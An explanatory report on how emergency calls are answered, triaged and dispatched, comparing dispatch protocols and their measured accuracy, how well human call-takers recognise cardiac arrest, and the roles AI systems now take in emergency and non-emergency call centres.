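# How AI should triage, escalate and defer when handling emergency voice calls

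## How an emergency call is handled and what AI does in it

An emergency call is a telephone call to a short public number, such as 911 in the United States or 999 in the United Kingdom, from someone who needs the police, the fire service or an ambulance straight away. A trained call-taker at an emergency call centre answers the call, questions the caller and gives instructions, and a dispatcher sends the crew. In some centres one person does both jobs. English ambulance services answered nearly 10 million 999 calls in the year to March 2026, according to *National Ambulance Data Full Data to March 2026* (2026), a bulletin from the Association of Ambulance Chief Executives (AACE).

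Over the past few years, emergency call centres have begun to use AI systems. Some transcribe calls, some suggest to the call-taker what may be wrong, and some talk to callers themselves. Anyone who runs one must decide how it should judge urgency, when it should pass a call to a human, and whose decision should stand when the human and the AI disagree. Those choices are hard to discuss without knowing what happens in a call.

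### From ringing to dispatch

Suppose a woman in England sees a man collapse at a bus stop and dials 999. Under NHS England's *Ambulance Quality Indicators* (2026), the official rules for timing ambulance services, the clock starts at T0, when BT, the telephone company that connects 999 calls, first tries to put her through. T1 is when a call-taker picks up and starts talking to her, and T5 is when the triage tool produces a dispatch code. English services took just over three seconds on average to pick up in the year to March 2026. In the US, NENA, the association of 911 professionals, sets a minimum of 90% of 911 calls answered within 15 seconds and recommends 95% within 20, according to the standard reproduced in Morgan 911's *Learn more about NENA Standards*.

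*Calling 911*, the US government's advice to the public, lists location first among the call-taker's questions. A crew can set off with only a vague idea of the problem, but it needs an address. The call-taker asks for the location even when an address is already on the screen, because the caller may not be at the phone's registered address and the line may drop, as King County's *What to do when you've called 9-1-1* explains. The call-taker also needs a callback number in case the line drops. A mobile phone without active service transmits no location and cannot receive a return call, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* on the same US government site. If a call from such a phone drops before the caller has given the address, the centre has no way to find them.

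The call-taker then asks what happened. A centre can send help once it has a location, a phone number and a rough idea of the problem. Berdan, interviewed in NFPA Journal (2023), the magazine of the US National Fire Protection Association, put the time needed for this at 60 seconds or less. On this view, a call-taker who needs three minutes has delayed help by two minutes that the patient may not have. England similarly requires every ambulance service to use a national set of pre-triage questions to identify Category 1 cases, the most urgent, as early as possible.

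The call-taker follows a dispatch protocol for the fuller questioning, a fixed set of questions and rules that turns the caller's answers into a priority code. This code is the urgency level, and it determines who goes and how fast. English ambulance services should reach Category 1 patients in 7 minutes on average and Category 2 patients in 18. They should reach nine in ten Category 3 patients within two hours and nine in ten Category 4 patients within three. If the call-taker assumes the man at the bus stop is drunk and asleep, the man may wait hours instead of minutes.

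After a call is coded, English ambulance services may hold dispatch for some Category 2 cases for up to 5 minutes while a clinical navigator, who screens the queue, decides whether a clinician should assess the patient by phone. The case can then wait up to another 10 minutes for that assessment. If the time runs out, it returns to its original place in the dispatch queue. Under extreme pressure, the limits rise to 10 and 30 minutes. Category 1 cases skip this review.

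Meanwhile the woman stays on the line. Call-takers at many American centres can talk a caller through first aid for choking, or through CPR (chest compressions for someone whose heart has stopped), and callers should hang up only when the call-taker tells them to. In England, call-takers may triage a case again if they get new information from a second call or by ringing the caller back, and they can change its category until an ambulance service vehicle arrives.

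### What a telephone hides

A call-taker can't see the patient's colour, take a pulse or look again ten minutes later, as a triage nurse in a hospital can. The caller has to notice and describe the warning signs, and may be someone across the road who has never met the patient. The signs that the US government tells people to call about include difficulty breathing, new confusion, bluish lips and being impossible to wake.

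Callers are also frightened, and their first account is often incomplete. King County asks them to be patient with questions that seem repetitive, because people often give fuller details the second time. Software that treats the first answer as final will miss details that a call-taker would get by asking again.

Call-takers have to interpret a call even when the line goes dead. People who dial 911 by mistake should stay on and explain, because a hang-up may look like an emergency and bring responders to the door. Fake calls from old phones without a service contract also take up time, because American centres must find out whether there is a real emergency.

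In England, more and more patients never get a visit that could correct a mistake made on the phone. Ambulance services resolve some cases by telephone advice or referral elsewhere, which they call "hear and treat". AACE reports that the daily number of these cases was 70% higher in March 2026 than in March 2023, while the number of patients transported by ambulance grew by 11%.

### Being right and wrong about urgency

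A few terms describe how well a call-taker or a system does this job, and what happens when the two disagree. Where possible, the examples use the man at the bus stop again. Their numbers are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example from a call |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Deciding from the caller's answers how urgent a case is and what response it gets | "He's on the ground and he won't wake up" puts the man ahead of a caller with a sprained ankle |
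| Under-triage | Giving a case less urgency than it needed | The call-taker codes the man as drunk, and his heart has stopped |
| Over-triage | Giving a case more urgency than it needed | An ambulance races to a man who turns out to be asleep |
| Sensitivity | The share of real emergencies that the call-taker or system recognises as such | Of 100 calls about a stopped heart, call-takers recognise 80: sensitivity is 80% |
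| Specificity | The share of cases without the emergency that the call-taker or system correctly recognises as being without it | Of 1,000 other calls, call-takers rightly rule out a stopped heart in 950: specificity is 95% |
| Positive predictive value | The share of alarms that turn out to be real emergencies | Those calls produce 80 true alarms and 50 false ones: the value is 62% |
| Escalation | Raising a call to a more urgent response or to a human | A caller with a noise complaint mentions a knife, and the system marks the call as urgent |
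| Handover | The transfer of a live call from the AI to a human call-taker | A call-taker comes on the line with the caller's address already on the screen |
| Deference | Letting the decision of a human or a protocol stand when the AI's own estimate differs | The system's estimate points to a stopped heart; the call-taker has just heard the man speak, codes a faint, and the code stands |

Measures of dispatch accuracy can change a great deal with the choice of denominator. *The triage performance of emergency medical dispatch prioritisation* compared the priorities that dispatch centres in the Western Cape of South Africa gave to cases with the triage by ambulance crews on the scene. Sensitivity was 53.7%, specificity 74.3% and positive predictive value 37.7%. These rates imply that about 220 of every 1,000 cases were truly urgent. The dispatch centres recognised about 120 of them and missed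 about 100, and they also gave high priority to about 200 cases that did not need it.

The study reports an under-triage rate of 15.3%, which is the share of low-priority cases that were truly urgent. It also reports a "modified undertriage" rate of 46.3%, which is the share of truly urgent cases that were given a low priority. Both rates are correct and count the same missed cases, so a buyer who hears that a product has a 15% under-triage rate should ask which denominator the vendor used.

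### What AI does in a call

AI systems take five roles in this process. They differ mainly in how much happens without a human listening.

The least autonomous systems transcribe or translate the caller's speech and show the text on the call-taker's screen. New Orleans uses translation software while call-takers wait for a human interpreter, as the director of its call centre, Karl Fasold, explained in *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 fact sheet from NTIA, part of the US Department of Commerce. Translation errors are harder to notice than transcription errors. A call-taker who reads a wrong house number in a transcript has also heard the right one and can correct it, but on a translated call there may be nobody who knows both languages, so the same error can go unnoticed.

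An advising system also suggests what the words may mean. The simplest kind scans the live transcript for keywords and shows the call-taker a written alert. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, presents this as a way to identify the emergency sooner and perhaps cut response times. A more ambitious kind estimates the chance that the patient's heart has stopped. In both cases, the call-taker decides. Callers may not know that software is analysing their calls. Seattle's fire department analysed medical 911 calls with AI for more than two years before the public heard of it, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026).

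Software first talks to callers when it filters repeat calls. One crash on a busy road can bring in many calls, each of which occupies a call-taker. *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026) describes a filter that runs when every call-taker is busy. An AI asks people calling from within 200 metres of a reported crash whether they are calling about it, and those who say yes and have nothing to add may hang up. Such a call is a closed call, meaning that the AI ends it before the caller has spoken to a human. The NTIA fact sheet sketches a broader version for disasters such as a building collapse. Everyone calling from inside the affected area would get a recorded safety message, while everyone calling from outside it would get a person. That design seems much riskier, since the people nearest a collapsed building are the most likely to be trapped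 in it.

On a non-emergency line, a public number for matters that need no immediate response, the AI can handle the whole conversation. Some callers will have an emergency anyway, so the system has to keep checking for one while it deals with routine enquiries. In Monterey County, California, an AI took 9,635 calls in April 2024 and resolved 2,920 of them, about 30%, without a call-taker. The county's 911 director presented this as a gain in efficiency, and it may well be one, but the figure does not show how many of those 2,920 callers should have reached a person.

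In its most autonomous role, AI answers the emergency line itself. *Emergency assistance*, a newspaper overview of the field in the Independent Tribune, reports that this remains rare. It is also easy to confuse with filtering. In July 2026 a newspaper headline announced that New Orleans would use AI to answer 911 calls "instead of a human". *911 gets an AI assist* (Poltorak, 2026) reports that the city's call-centre authority called the article highly inaccurate and pointed out that it had used the tool for two years and only for calls near a known crash. The headline was still partly right, because those callers had dialled 911 and an AI answered.

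### Adoption and the shortage of staff

The newest figure on AI adoption in US 911 centres dates from 3 December 2026. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 42% of centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on the "State of AI in Public Safety" survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. The figure combines centres that run AI on live calls every day with those still looking at products, so it is best read as an upper limit on actual use, and the real share is probably well below it.

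The respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and they broadly agreed that it will never replace human workers. Grouping these tasks together is slightly odd, because a human still hears every word of a call that AI transcribes, while the AI may be the only listener on a non-emergency line. Most non-emergency calls are routine, but someone still has to spot any that turn out to be emergencies.

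Centres use AI for non-emergency calls because the same staff answer those calls and 911 calls. Under the NENA standard, the telecommunicators on duty answer every incoming line, taking 911 calls first, then non-emergency lines, then administrative ones. Each complaint about a barking dog therefore occupies someone who could be free for the next 911 call. Brazos County in Texas handled 200,000 non-emergency calls in one year, four times its number of true emergencies, according to Daily Dispatch's *Brazos County 911 center introduces AI to handle non-emergency calls*. In August 2026, Westcomm Regional Dispatch in Massachusetts announced that it would phase in AI for its non-emergency calls, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026).

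Emergency call centres are also short of staff. In a 2025 survey of 1,379 call-centre staff and managers, 74% reported open positions and 58% difficulty in hiring, and burnout was the top staffing concern, according to Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*. The figures match those of the "Pulse of 9-1-1" survey, which NENA ran with the technology company Carbyne, according to NENA's *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025). Carbyne sells the tool that New Orleans uses, so it has an interest in how serious the shortage looks. But the New Orleans authority also told Tyler that 911 centres across the country cannot fill their posts even when they have the money.

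## How dispatch protocols turn a caller's answers into a priority

Dispatch protocols differ mainly in how much they leave to the call-taker's judgement. In some centres the call-taker reads scripted questions and software works out the priority code. In others a nurse or paramedic chooses both the questions and the code. An AI system that takes calls, or advises the people who do, will usually have to fit one of these arrangements and will take on its errors.

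### Three ways to reach a code

The Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), the most widespread design, is a script. The call-taker first asks entry questions to establish whether the patient is awake and breathing, then chooses the chief complaint, or main problem, from a numbered list. Each complaint has its own key questions. According to Fraizer in *Completely Alert?*, the two most common are whether the patient is completely alert and whether the patient is breathing normally. These cover consciousness and breathing in more detail than the entry questions, since a patient can be awake but confused, or breathing but struggling.

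The caller's answers lead to a determinant code, the MPDS term for a priority code. In the code 10-D-1, the 10 stands for chest pain, the D for the level of urgency and the 1 for the finding that put the patient at that level. The levels run from Echo, the most urgent, through Delta, Charlie, Bravo and Alpha to Omega. Scott and Clawson (2026), who write for the academy that maintains MPDS, stress in *Does The MPDS Over-Triage?* that the local ambulance agency alone decides what to send for each code. Quebec, for example, keeps the MPDS questions and codes, but a provincial committee attaches its own priorities to them, as Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system*.

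MPDS call-takers have little room to depart from the script. They choose the complaint and decide when an answer needs clarifying, but they may not assign a lower-priority code because the caller sounds calm. *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error* (Scott, Clawson and colleagues, 2025) compares the call-taker to a triage nurse at the hospital door, who sorts patients but doesn't send anyone home.

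Criteria-based dispatch, which is common in the Nordic countries, relies on guided clinical judgement. *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre* (Dami, Golay and colleagues, 2015) describes how it works in the Swiss canton of Vaud. The call-takers are nurses and paramedics with at least five years of field experience. They must ask about consciousness and breathing, mainly to detect cardiac arrest, and must assign every call a keyword from a fixed list. Otherwise, they ask what they think appropriate. They give a call the top priority only if they believe the patient's life is at risk.

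Call-takers without clinical training use NHS Pathways to rule out the most serious conditions first. Half of English ambulance services use it, as does the 111 line for less urgent problems, according to the Royal College of General Practitioners' page *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*. NHS Pathways' *How it works* describes three modules. Module 0 covers consciousness, breathing, choking and fits, along with conditions that callers tend to name correctly, such as a heart attack. A serious enough answer triggers an ambulance and ends the triage questions. Otherwise the call-taker moves to Module 1, picks the main symptom on a body map and works down towards milder possibilities, so a long interview generally means a less serious problem. Only clinicians can open Module 2, where they check earlier assessments or take over calls that have become too complex. A call-taker who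 can't identify a main symptom should ask a clinician rather than improvise.

### One chest-pain call

Suppose a man rings about a 58-year-old colleague with chest pain. The colleague is awake and breathing, so an MPDS call-taker chooses complaint 10. The colleague is alert. When the call-taker asks about his breathing, the caller says it hurts when he breathes in. Pain on breathing in does not count as abnormal breathing under the "First Law of Chest Pain", which a dispatch supervisor quotes in a letter to the IAED Journal, the magazine of the MPDS academy. The colleague can speak in full sentences, has not changed colour, is not clammy and has never had heart trouble.

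He gets a Charlie code, 10-C-3, because he is over 35, even though every answer has been reassuring. For 10-C-3, the protocol's makers suggest one ambulance with an advanced crew, driving without lights and sirens. If he had been clammy, he would have had a Delta code and an immediate response with lights and sirens. A 30-year-old with the same answers gets only an Alpha code in ICEMA's *Medical Priority Dispatch Minimum Response Assignments for Emergency Medical Dispatch (EMD) Categories* (2025), the list that an emergency medical agency in inland California uses. That list also puts a history of heart attack or angina at Charlie, whereas Scott and Clawson put it at Delta. Software that applies the wrong version of the table will therefore get some codes wrong even if it interprets every answer correctly.

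The caller may not know whether his colleague with chest pain has had heart trouble. Clawson and Patterson's *Relatively Unknown* explains that MPDS software converts "unknown" into a yes or a no, depending on the complaint, the probabilities and the risk. When a patient has a seizure, for example, the software treats "unknown" as a no for diabetes, because most people aren't diabetic, but as a yes for epilepsy, because a seizure makes epilepsy likely. For the colleague, a default of no would leave the code at 10-C-3, and a default of yes would send an ambulance with lights and sirens.

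Clawson and Patterson also advise call-takers to accept "No, I don't think so" as a no unless the caller expresses real doubt. An AI that recorded every such answer as "unknown" would rely on these defaults for many more decisions.

Some complaints have a separate code for missing information. IAED Journal's *Unknown Status/Other Codes Not Applicable* describes it as a rare fallback, used when the call-taker knows the complaint but can't confirm that the patient is alert and breathing normally, and no higher code fits. ICEMA lists such a code for strokes and allergic reactions but not for chest pain.

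Finland's computer-assisted protocol, ERICA, is more cautious. It generates the code automatically, and the response is always urgent if the caller is not with the patient. Salminen, Kaartinen and colleagues (2023) found in *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers* that 66 of 75 such patients (88%) did not need an urgent response. Clinical judgement does not prevent mis-triage either. In Vaud, "undefined problem" was the keyword for 60% of missions and accounted for 38% of the over-triage and 84% of the under-triage.

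### How often the codes match what others find later

Researchers test priority codes by comparing them with a reference standard, a later and better-informed judgement of how urgent the case was. Nicoletta and colleagues used the ambulance crew's decision on whether to drive the patient to hospital urgently. Salminen and colleagues combined the crew's assessment with the treatment the crew gave. Dami and colleagues used the NACA score, a severity scale on which 4 means vital signs may deteriorate. Nilsbakken, Wisborg and colleagues (2025), in *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway*, used an injury score from the national trauma registry.

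Two English studies of callers with suspected COVID-19 used a longer-term outcome, death or organ support within 30 days. Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage*, studied calls to 999 that Yorkshire's ambulance service triaged with a pandemic version of MPDS. *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* covers NHS Pathways on the 111 line and counts any advice to be seen within four hours as urgent. The figures for Perth and Italy come from Bohm and Kurland's (2018) review of 18 studies, *The accuracy of medical dispatch*.

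In the table, under-triage is a share of low-priority cases and over-triage is a share of high-priority cases. Some of the rates were recalculated this way from the published counts or predictive values. Nilsbakken and colleagues instead report 15% under-triage and 89% over-triage, because they divide by all severe injuries and all minor injuries, respectively.

| Protocol and place | Study | Design and sample | Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity | Under-triage | Over-triage |
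|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPDS codes with local priorities, Quebec | Nicoletta and colleagues | Retrospective, 96,099 dispatches | Crew chose urgent transport | 94.5% | 25.0% | 5.4% | 75.7% |
| MPDS, Perth | Bohm and Kurland | Retrospective, 211,473 dispatches | Crew judged condition time-critical on leaving the scene | 93.3% | 48.6% | 0.5% | 94.2% |
| MPDS pandemic questions, Yorkshire | Marincowitz and colleagues | Cohort from linked records, 12,653 callers | Death or organ support within 30 days | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3.5% | 87.5% |
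| NHS Pathways, 111 line | *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* | Observational cohort, 40,261 callers | Death or organ support within 30 days | 74.2% | 61.5% | 1.3% | 94.4% |
| ERICA, Finland | Salminen and colleagues | Prospective, 6,416 dispatches | Crew's assessment and treatment | 85% | 71% | 3% | 71% |
| Criteria-based, Vaud | Dami and colleagues | Retrospective, 27,886 missions | NACA score of 4 or more | 86% | 48% | 4.6% | 78% |
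| Criteria-based, Oslo region | Nilsbakken and colleagues | Retrospective, 3,633 trauma patients | Severe against minor injury score | 85% | 11% | 47% | 62% |
| Nurses' own judgement, Italy | Bohm and Kurland | Retrospective, 53,606 calls | Patient needed a physician's intervention | 78.0% | 83.8% | 3.1% | 63.4% |

The rows measure different things, so the table shouldn't be read as a ranking. Perth has a much higher specificity than Quebec but more over-triage, because only about 3% of its cases were time-critical, compared with 20% in Quebec. When emergencies are that rare, even a fairly selective protocol sends most of its urgent ambulances to people who don't need them. The Oslo figures look poor partly because the trauma registry mostly holds patients who had serious injuries or for whom a hospital had called out its trauma team. It leaves out the many minor falls that call-takers rightly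 gave a low priority. Only about a third of the Yorkshire patients who died or needed organ support did so within three days, so that study partly tests whether a call-taker can predict the course of a disease.

Dami and colleagues conclude that nobody can rank dispatch systems on such figures. Bohm and Kurland rate the overall evidence for dispatch systems' accuracy as low to very low. A vendor who reports that an AI system "beats the protocol" should therefore have tested both on the same calls against the same reference standard.

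Nicoletta and colleagues made one such comparison by applying the standard MPDS priorities to calls that Quebec had prioritized with its own. The standard priorities caught 90.0% of urgent cases, compared with 94.5% for Quebec's, but their specificity was higher, at 32.6% compared with 25.0%. The callers, questions and answers were the same, so the differences came from the table that turns codes into priorities.

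Overall rates also don't show which patients are missed. Among severely injured patients in the Oslo region, women had 81% higher odds than men of getting too low a priority, after adjustment for age, type of accident and other factors. People over 66 made up about half of the patients whom call-takers under-triaged, often after a simple fall. In Yorkshire, among patients who went on to die or need organ support, women had almost twice the odds that men had of being refused an ambulance, though that estimate rests on only 70 missed patients. An AI trained on past codes could easily learn these disparities.

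### Why protocols over-triage by design

Missing a heart attack is worse than sending an ambulance to a pulled muscle, so protocol writers choose rules that err towards sending one. *Pharmacy First Referrals Requiring Escalation*, Community Pharmacy Devon's note to pharmacists about patients referred by 111, calls NHS Pathways a "risk-averse system".

Scott and Clawson go further and dispute that most of this is error. They argue that a code records the patient's risk at the time of the call, so it should not be judged by what the crew finds later. A patient with diabetes may be too drowsy to answer during the call and fully alert when the crew arrives, but the call-taker was still right to code him as not alert. The argument is persuasive, particularly for chest pain, where a normal first examination does not rule out a heart attack. But taken strictly, it would excuse almost any amount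 of over-triage, because nearly every caller has some risk.

Scott and colleagues also object that the Quebec study, when it assessed standard MPDS, counted all Charlie, Delta and Echo codes as urgent, even though the system's makers recommend driving to one Charlie code, 10-C-3, without sirens. The objection is fair, but the grouping explains only part of the result. When Nicoletta and colleagues repeated the analysis of Quebec's own priorities without P3, a large and mixed middle level, over-triage fell only from 75.7% to 66.2%. Even at the top level, which Quebec reserves for immediate threats to life, crews judged 51% of patients stable.

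The codes still indicate how likely a patient is to be unstable. Crews judged 49% of patients unstable or potentially unstable at that top level, 32.5% at the next, 14.1% at P3 and about 5% at the two lowest. A planner could use these differences to justify withholding sirens at P3 without changing the response at higher levels.

Chest pain shows how far the table itself limits accuracy. In Quebec, every answer on the chest-pain card led to an urgent priority, so all 11,183 chest-pain calls received one. Crews judged 70% of those patients stable, even though their own list of reasons for urgent transport includes chest pain in anyone over 35. Sensitivity was 100% and specificity zero, and better questioning could not have changed either number. Finland's protocol allows a lower priority for chest pain. Of 631 chest-pain patients there, 115 received one, and 5 of those 115 proved urgent.

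### Auditing compliance

Ambulance services check their call-takers by listening to calls. *Telephone Triage Audit and Practice Development* (2025), a policy of the English ambulance trust SECAmb, sets six audits a month, five of them live, for new, part-time or struggling staff, and three for staff who perform consistently well. An auditor who hears an imminent danger to the patient during a live audit must step in and, if necessary, take over the call.

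A recorded NHS Pathways call that scores below 86% is non-compliant, and the auditor then grades the risk. If the risk is low, the call-taker gets feedback when next available. If it is high, meaning the auditor doubts that the call-taker should keep taking calls, the auditor alerts a senior manager immediately. If the call-taker contests the result, two other experienced auditors score the call again. The original result stands if the new score is within 10 marks of the first and on the same side of the pass line. Auditors compare their marking every quarter to keep it consistent.

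Three audits a month cover at most 1.5% of an experienced call-taker's work, since SECAmb treats 200 calls a month as the threshold for regular practice. NHS Pathways' *Training and continuous quality improvement (CQI)* (2023) describes a broader check, in which managers look at each person's call lengths, referral patterns and rate of transfers to clinicians. Software that logs every question and answer would let a centre check all its calls for skipped questions, whether a human or an AI took the call.

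But an audit score measures how well the call-taker handled the call, not whether the code matched the patient's condition, and there seems to be no good evidence that closer compliance makes codes more accurate. *Dispatch guideline adherence and response interval*, a Norwegian study, makes an indirect argument that call-takers who skip questions may miss important facts and under-triage the patient. It cites Italian research on patients who died after call-takers coded them as non-urgent. Those calls were shorter than others, and the call-takers had gathered too little vital information. However, most of the callers were relatives who reported nothing life-threatening, so a complete interview might have led to the same code.

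### Scripts or clinical judgement

There are strong practical reasons to use scripts. A service can train people without a clinical background to follow them, two call-takers who hear the same answers should reach the same code, and an auditor can find the exact question where a call went wrong. Protocol writers can also build in fixes for known mistakes. For example, some callers answer "yes" when asked if the patient is alert, then describe someone who plainly isn't. Braunschweiger, writing in the academy's magazine, reports that MPDS added 17 such descriptions as answer choices on its "sick person" protocol, so that the call-taker can code what the caller described. Scripts are also easier to automate. In *DispatchMAS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) have already had a language model follow a call protocol in simulated emergencies.

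Looser guidance is harder to check. *Dispatch accuracy of physician-staffed emergency medical services in trauma care*, a study from south-east Norway, found under-triage of 20% to 32% in decisions to send a physician-staffed unit and concluded that the criteria were too vague for accurate dispatch.

Clinicians can account for circumstances that a script does not cover. In Vaud, eight patients with the highest severity score did not get a top-priority response. Dami and colleagues explain that the call-takers chose this deliberately because they believed death was certain or palliative care was appropriate. A rigid script might have sent a crew with sirens to a planned death at home.

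It is much less clear whether clinicians are better at spotting emergencies. *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers*, from Sweden, compared dispatchers working alone with dispatchers supported by nurses. Those working alone recognised a larger share of the most urgent patients but a smaller share of the least urgent. The two groups handled different mixes of calls, with 45% and 33% in the most urgent categories, so nurse support may not explain the difference. But in an earlier Swedish study of chest pain, dispatchers with a medical background were also more likely to miss life-threatening cases.

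The Italian nurses fit this pattern, with the highest specificity in the table but a sensitivity of only 78%. Finland's rigid protocol is an exception, with a specificity of 71%. On this rather thin evidence, clinicians seem most useful for deciding who can safely wait, after scripted questions have screened for conditions that can't wait. NHS Pathways already divides the work in roughly this way, and an AI system could similarly send a call to a clinician when it might lower the priority.

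## How well human call-takers recognise emergencies

To judge whether an AI is good enough at spotting emergencies, a call centre needs to know how good people are at it. The best evidence is on cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. Ambulance crews can confirm an arrest when they arrive, and several countries keep registries of arrests, so researchers can check the recorded call to see whether the call-taker noticed. Quick recognition also matters because the chance of survival falls by 10% for every minute without CPR, according to an estimate cited in *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?* (Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues, 2026).

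### How many arrests call-takers recognise, and how fast

In *Recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency calls*, Viereck, Møller and colleagues (2017) reviewed 16 studies covering 6,955 patients. The median recognition rate, or sensitivity, was 73.9%. The lowest was 14.1%, in an Italian service that used no decision tool, and the highest was 96.9%, in Taiwan.

Differences in skill can't explain all of that range, because the studies measured recognition differently and didn't all include the same kinds of calls. Six counted an arrest as recognised if the call got the right dispatch code, three went by what people said on the recording, and one by whether the centre had sent two ambulances. Some left out callers who were not with the patient, which removes many of the hardest calls. Viereck and colleagues had to exclude several studies that reported the share of suspected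 arrests that were real as if it were the share of real arrests that were recognised.

*Diagnosis of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest by Emergency Medical Dispatch* (Drennan, Geri and colleagues, 2020), a larger review of 47 studies, found a somewhat higher median sensitivity of 79%, with a range from 46% to 98%. Median specificity was 99%, though only 12 studies allowed it to be calculated. Even so, about a quarter of the alarms in the median study were false, because cardiac arrests are so rare. The reviewers saw no obvious difference between protocols, or between call-takers with and without a medical education.

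Measured recognition rates depend on what counts as recognition. In England, *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest* (Watkins, Jones and colleagues, 2021) examined a year of calls about patients whom ambulances took to one hospital. Call-takers gave the right code to 134 of 184 arrests, or 72.8%. In 12 of the 50 missed cases, however, the call-taker gave CPR instructions later in the call, apparently having recognised the arrest after choosing the code. Counting those cases raises the rate to 79%. Published rates for Copenhagen's call-takers also vary, from 71% in one study to 90.5% in a later trial of AI alerts that Puticiu, Pop and colleagues (2025) describe in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. A vendor could therefore make its AI look better by comparing it with one of the lower published rates.

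The 71% comes from *Description of call handling in emergency medical dispatch centres in Scandinavia* (2021), in which Hardeland, Claesson and colleagues compared 200 calls from each of three capitals. They counted an arrest as recognised if the call-taker indicated that someone should perform CPR. Nobody had started CPR before any of these calls.

| Measure | Copenhagen | Stockholm | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|
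| Call-taker raised abnormal breathing | 34% | 7% | 98% |
| Call-taker recognised the arrest | 71% | 83% | 96% |
| Median time to recognition | 1 min 16 s | 1 min 53 s | 1 min 19 s |
| Median time to first chest compression | 2 min 35 s | 3 min 50 s | 2 min 58 s |

Hardeland and colleagues quote suggested goals of recognising 95% of cardiac arrests when the call-taker can assess consciousness and breathing, recognising them within one minute, and starting CPR within two minutes. Only Oslo met the first goal, and no city's median met either time limit. *Telephone-assisted CPR*, a literature review, reports similar recognition times of 60 to 170 seconds from the start of the call.

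Some of this delay is hard to avoid. In the 200 Scottish calls that Farquharson and colleagues analysed, call-takers needed a median of 36 seconds to get the location and contact details. After they identified the arrest, another 151 seconds passed before the first compression, while callers struggled to move a heavy patient, worried about doing harm or couldn't hear the instructions. Software that recognises an arrest ten seconds sooner leaves most of the delay between recognition and the first compression.

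### Why call-takers miss arrests

Many patients in cardiac arrest seem to be breathing because they may gasp, snore or take an occasional heavy breath in the first minutes after the heart stops. Doctors call this agonal breathing, and it does not keep the patient alive. Kirby, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, reviewed 32 studies and found that the difficulty of recognising agonal breathing dominated the evidence. In Ontario, it was present in 22.7% of arrests but accounted for 47.6% of the missed ones, according to *Multi-centre implementation of an Educational program*.

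Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues (2024) reviewed 62 studies in *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*. They report that call-takers are less likely to recognise a cardiac arrest when the patient has agonal breathing, although these patients are more likely to survive. Call-takers are more likely to recognise an arrest when the caller says the patient is dead, but those patients are less likely to survive. A recognition rate that counts every arrest equally therefore probably overstates how well call-takers recognise arrests in people they could save. The same would be true of an AI, so a buyer should ask for its sensitivity on calls with agonal breathing.

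The wording of the question also matters. MPDS has call-takers ask whether the patient is breathing, which is a yes-or-no question, but callers often answer with something in between. In *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?*, Perera, Riou and colleagues (2025) listened to 375 Western Australian calls that call-takers had coded as arrests, and sorted the callers' descriptions into 23 categories. In 32 calls the caller said that the patient was breathing, but 22 of those patients (69%) were in cardiac arrest. Nearly half of those 32 callers also said at some point that the patient wasn't breathing. When callers were unsure, 77% of the patients were in arrest. These percentages don't apply to every unconscious patient, because the sample contains only calls that call-takers already thought were arrests. But an AI that recorded "yes" and went to the next question would have lost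 the details that led the call-takers to the right code.

Asking whether the patient is breathing *normally* should help, and Hardeland and colleagues suggest that this may be the main reason for Oslo's lead. But in their data, Stockholm's call-takers raised abnormal breathing far less often than Copenhagen's and still recognised more arrests. Oslo had also run a training programme a year and a half earlier, which could also explain its lead. Kirby and colleagues found better evidence for more concrete checks, such as asking the caller to put a hand on the patient's belly or to watch the breathing for ten seconds.

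Call-takers sometimes ask about breathing late or not at all, which can happen when the caller opens with a diagnosis and the call-taker pursues it. Seizure-like symptoms often mislead call-takers, and Juul Grabmayr and colleagues report them in 4% to 12% of cardiac arrest calls. Yet only about 2% of calls describing a seizure turn out to be arrests, so a call-taker who accepts the caller's description is usually right. Kirby and colleagues report that adding a question about regular breathing to the MPDS seizure protocol improved recognition. But they also cite a Finnish study in which call-takers followed the script on consciousness and breathing in only 52% of calls, and recognised no more arrests when they did.

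In the English calls, callers described an unconscious patient with absent, ineffective or noisy breathing in 79.8% of cardiac arrests. Call-takers correctly coded 72.8% of arrests, a difference that could be due to chance. If a rule flagged every call with such a description, fewer than one in five flagged calls would be arrests, whereas 64% of the call-takers' arrest codes were correct. The call-takers were evidently using something beyond this description.

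Some callers can't answer the call-taker's questions because they are in another room or another town. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues found that such callers delay or prevent recognition, but no study had looked at them specifically, and 16 studies published since 2014 had excluded them. The published recognition rates are therefore probably too high for a centre that gets many calls from worried relatives or alarm companies.

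Several studies found that a caller's distress slows the questioning. But in a Taiwanese study that Kirby and colleagues cite, recognition was highest when callers were hysterical or yelling. French researchers found that a calm caller can falsely reassure the call-taker, and an AI that took a steady voice as a sign of a minor problem would make the same mistake.

### Stroke, heart attacks and police calls

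Call-takers recognise stroke less reliably. Viereck and colleagues cite rates of 31% to 66%, so an AI could match call-takers and still miss a third or more of strokes. For acute coronary syndrome, which covers heart attacks and closely related conditions, Bohm and Kurland report a sensitivity of 82.6%. That figure comes from people who called about chest pain, so it leaves out patients who had a heart attack without chest pain.

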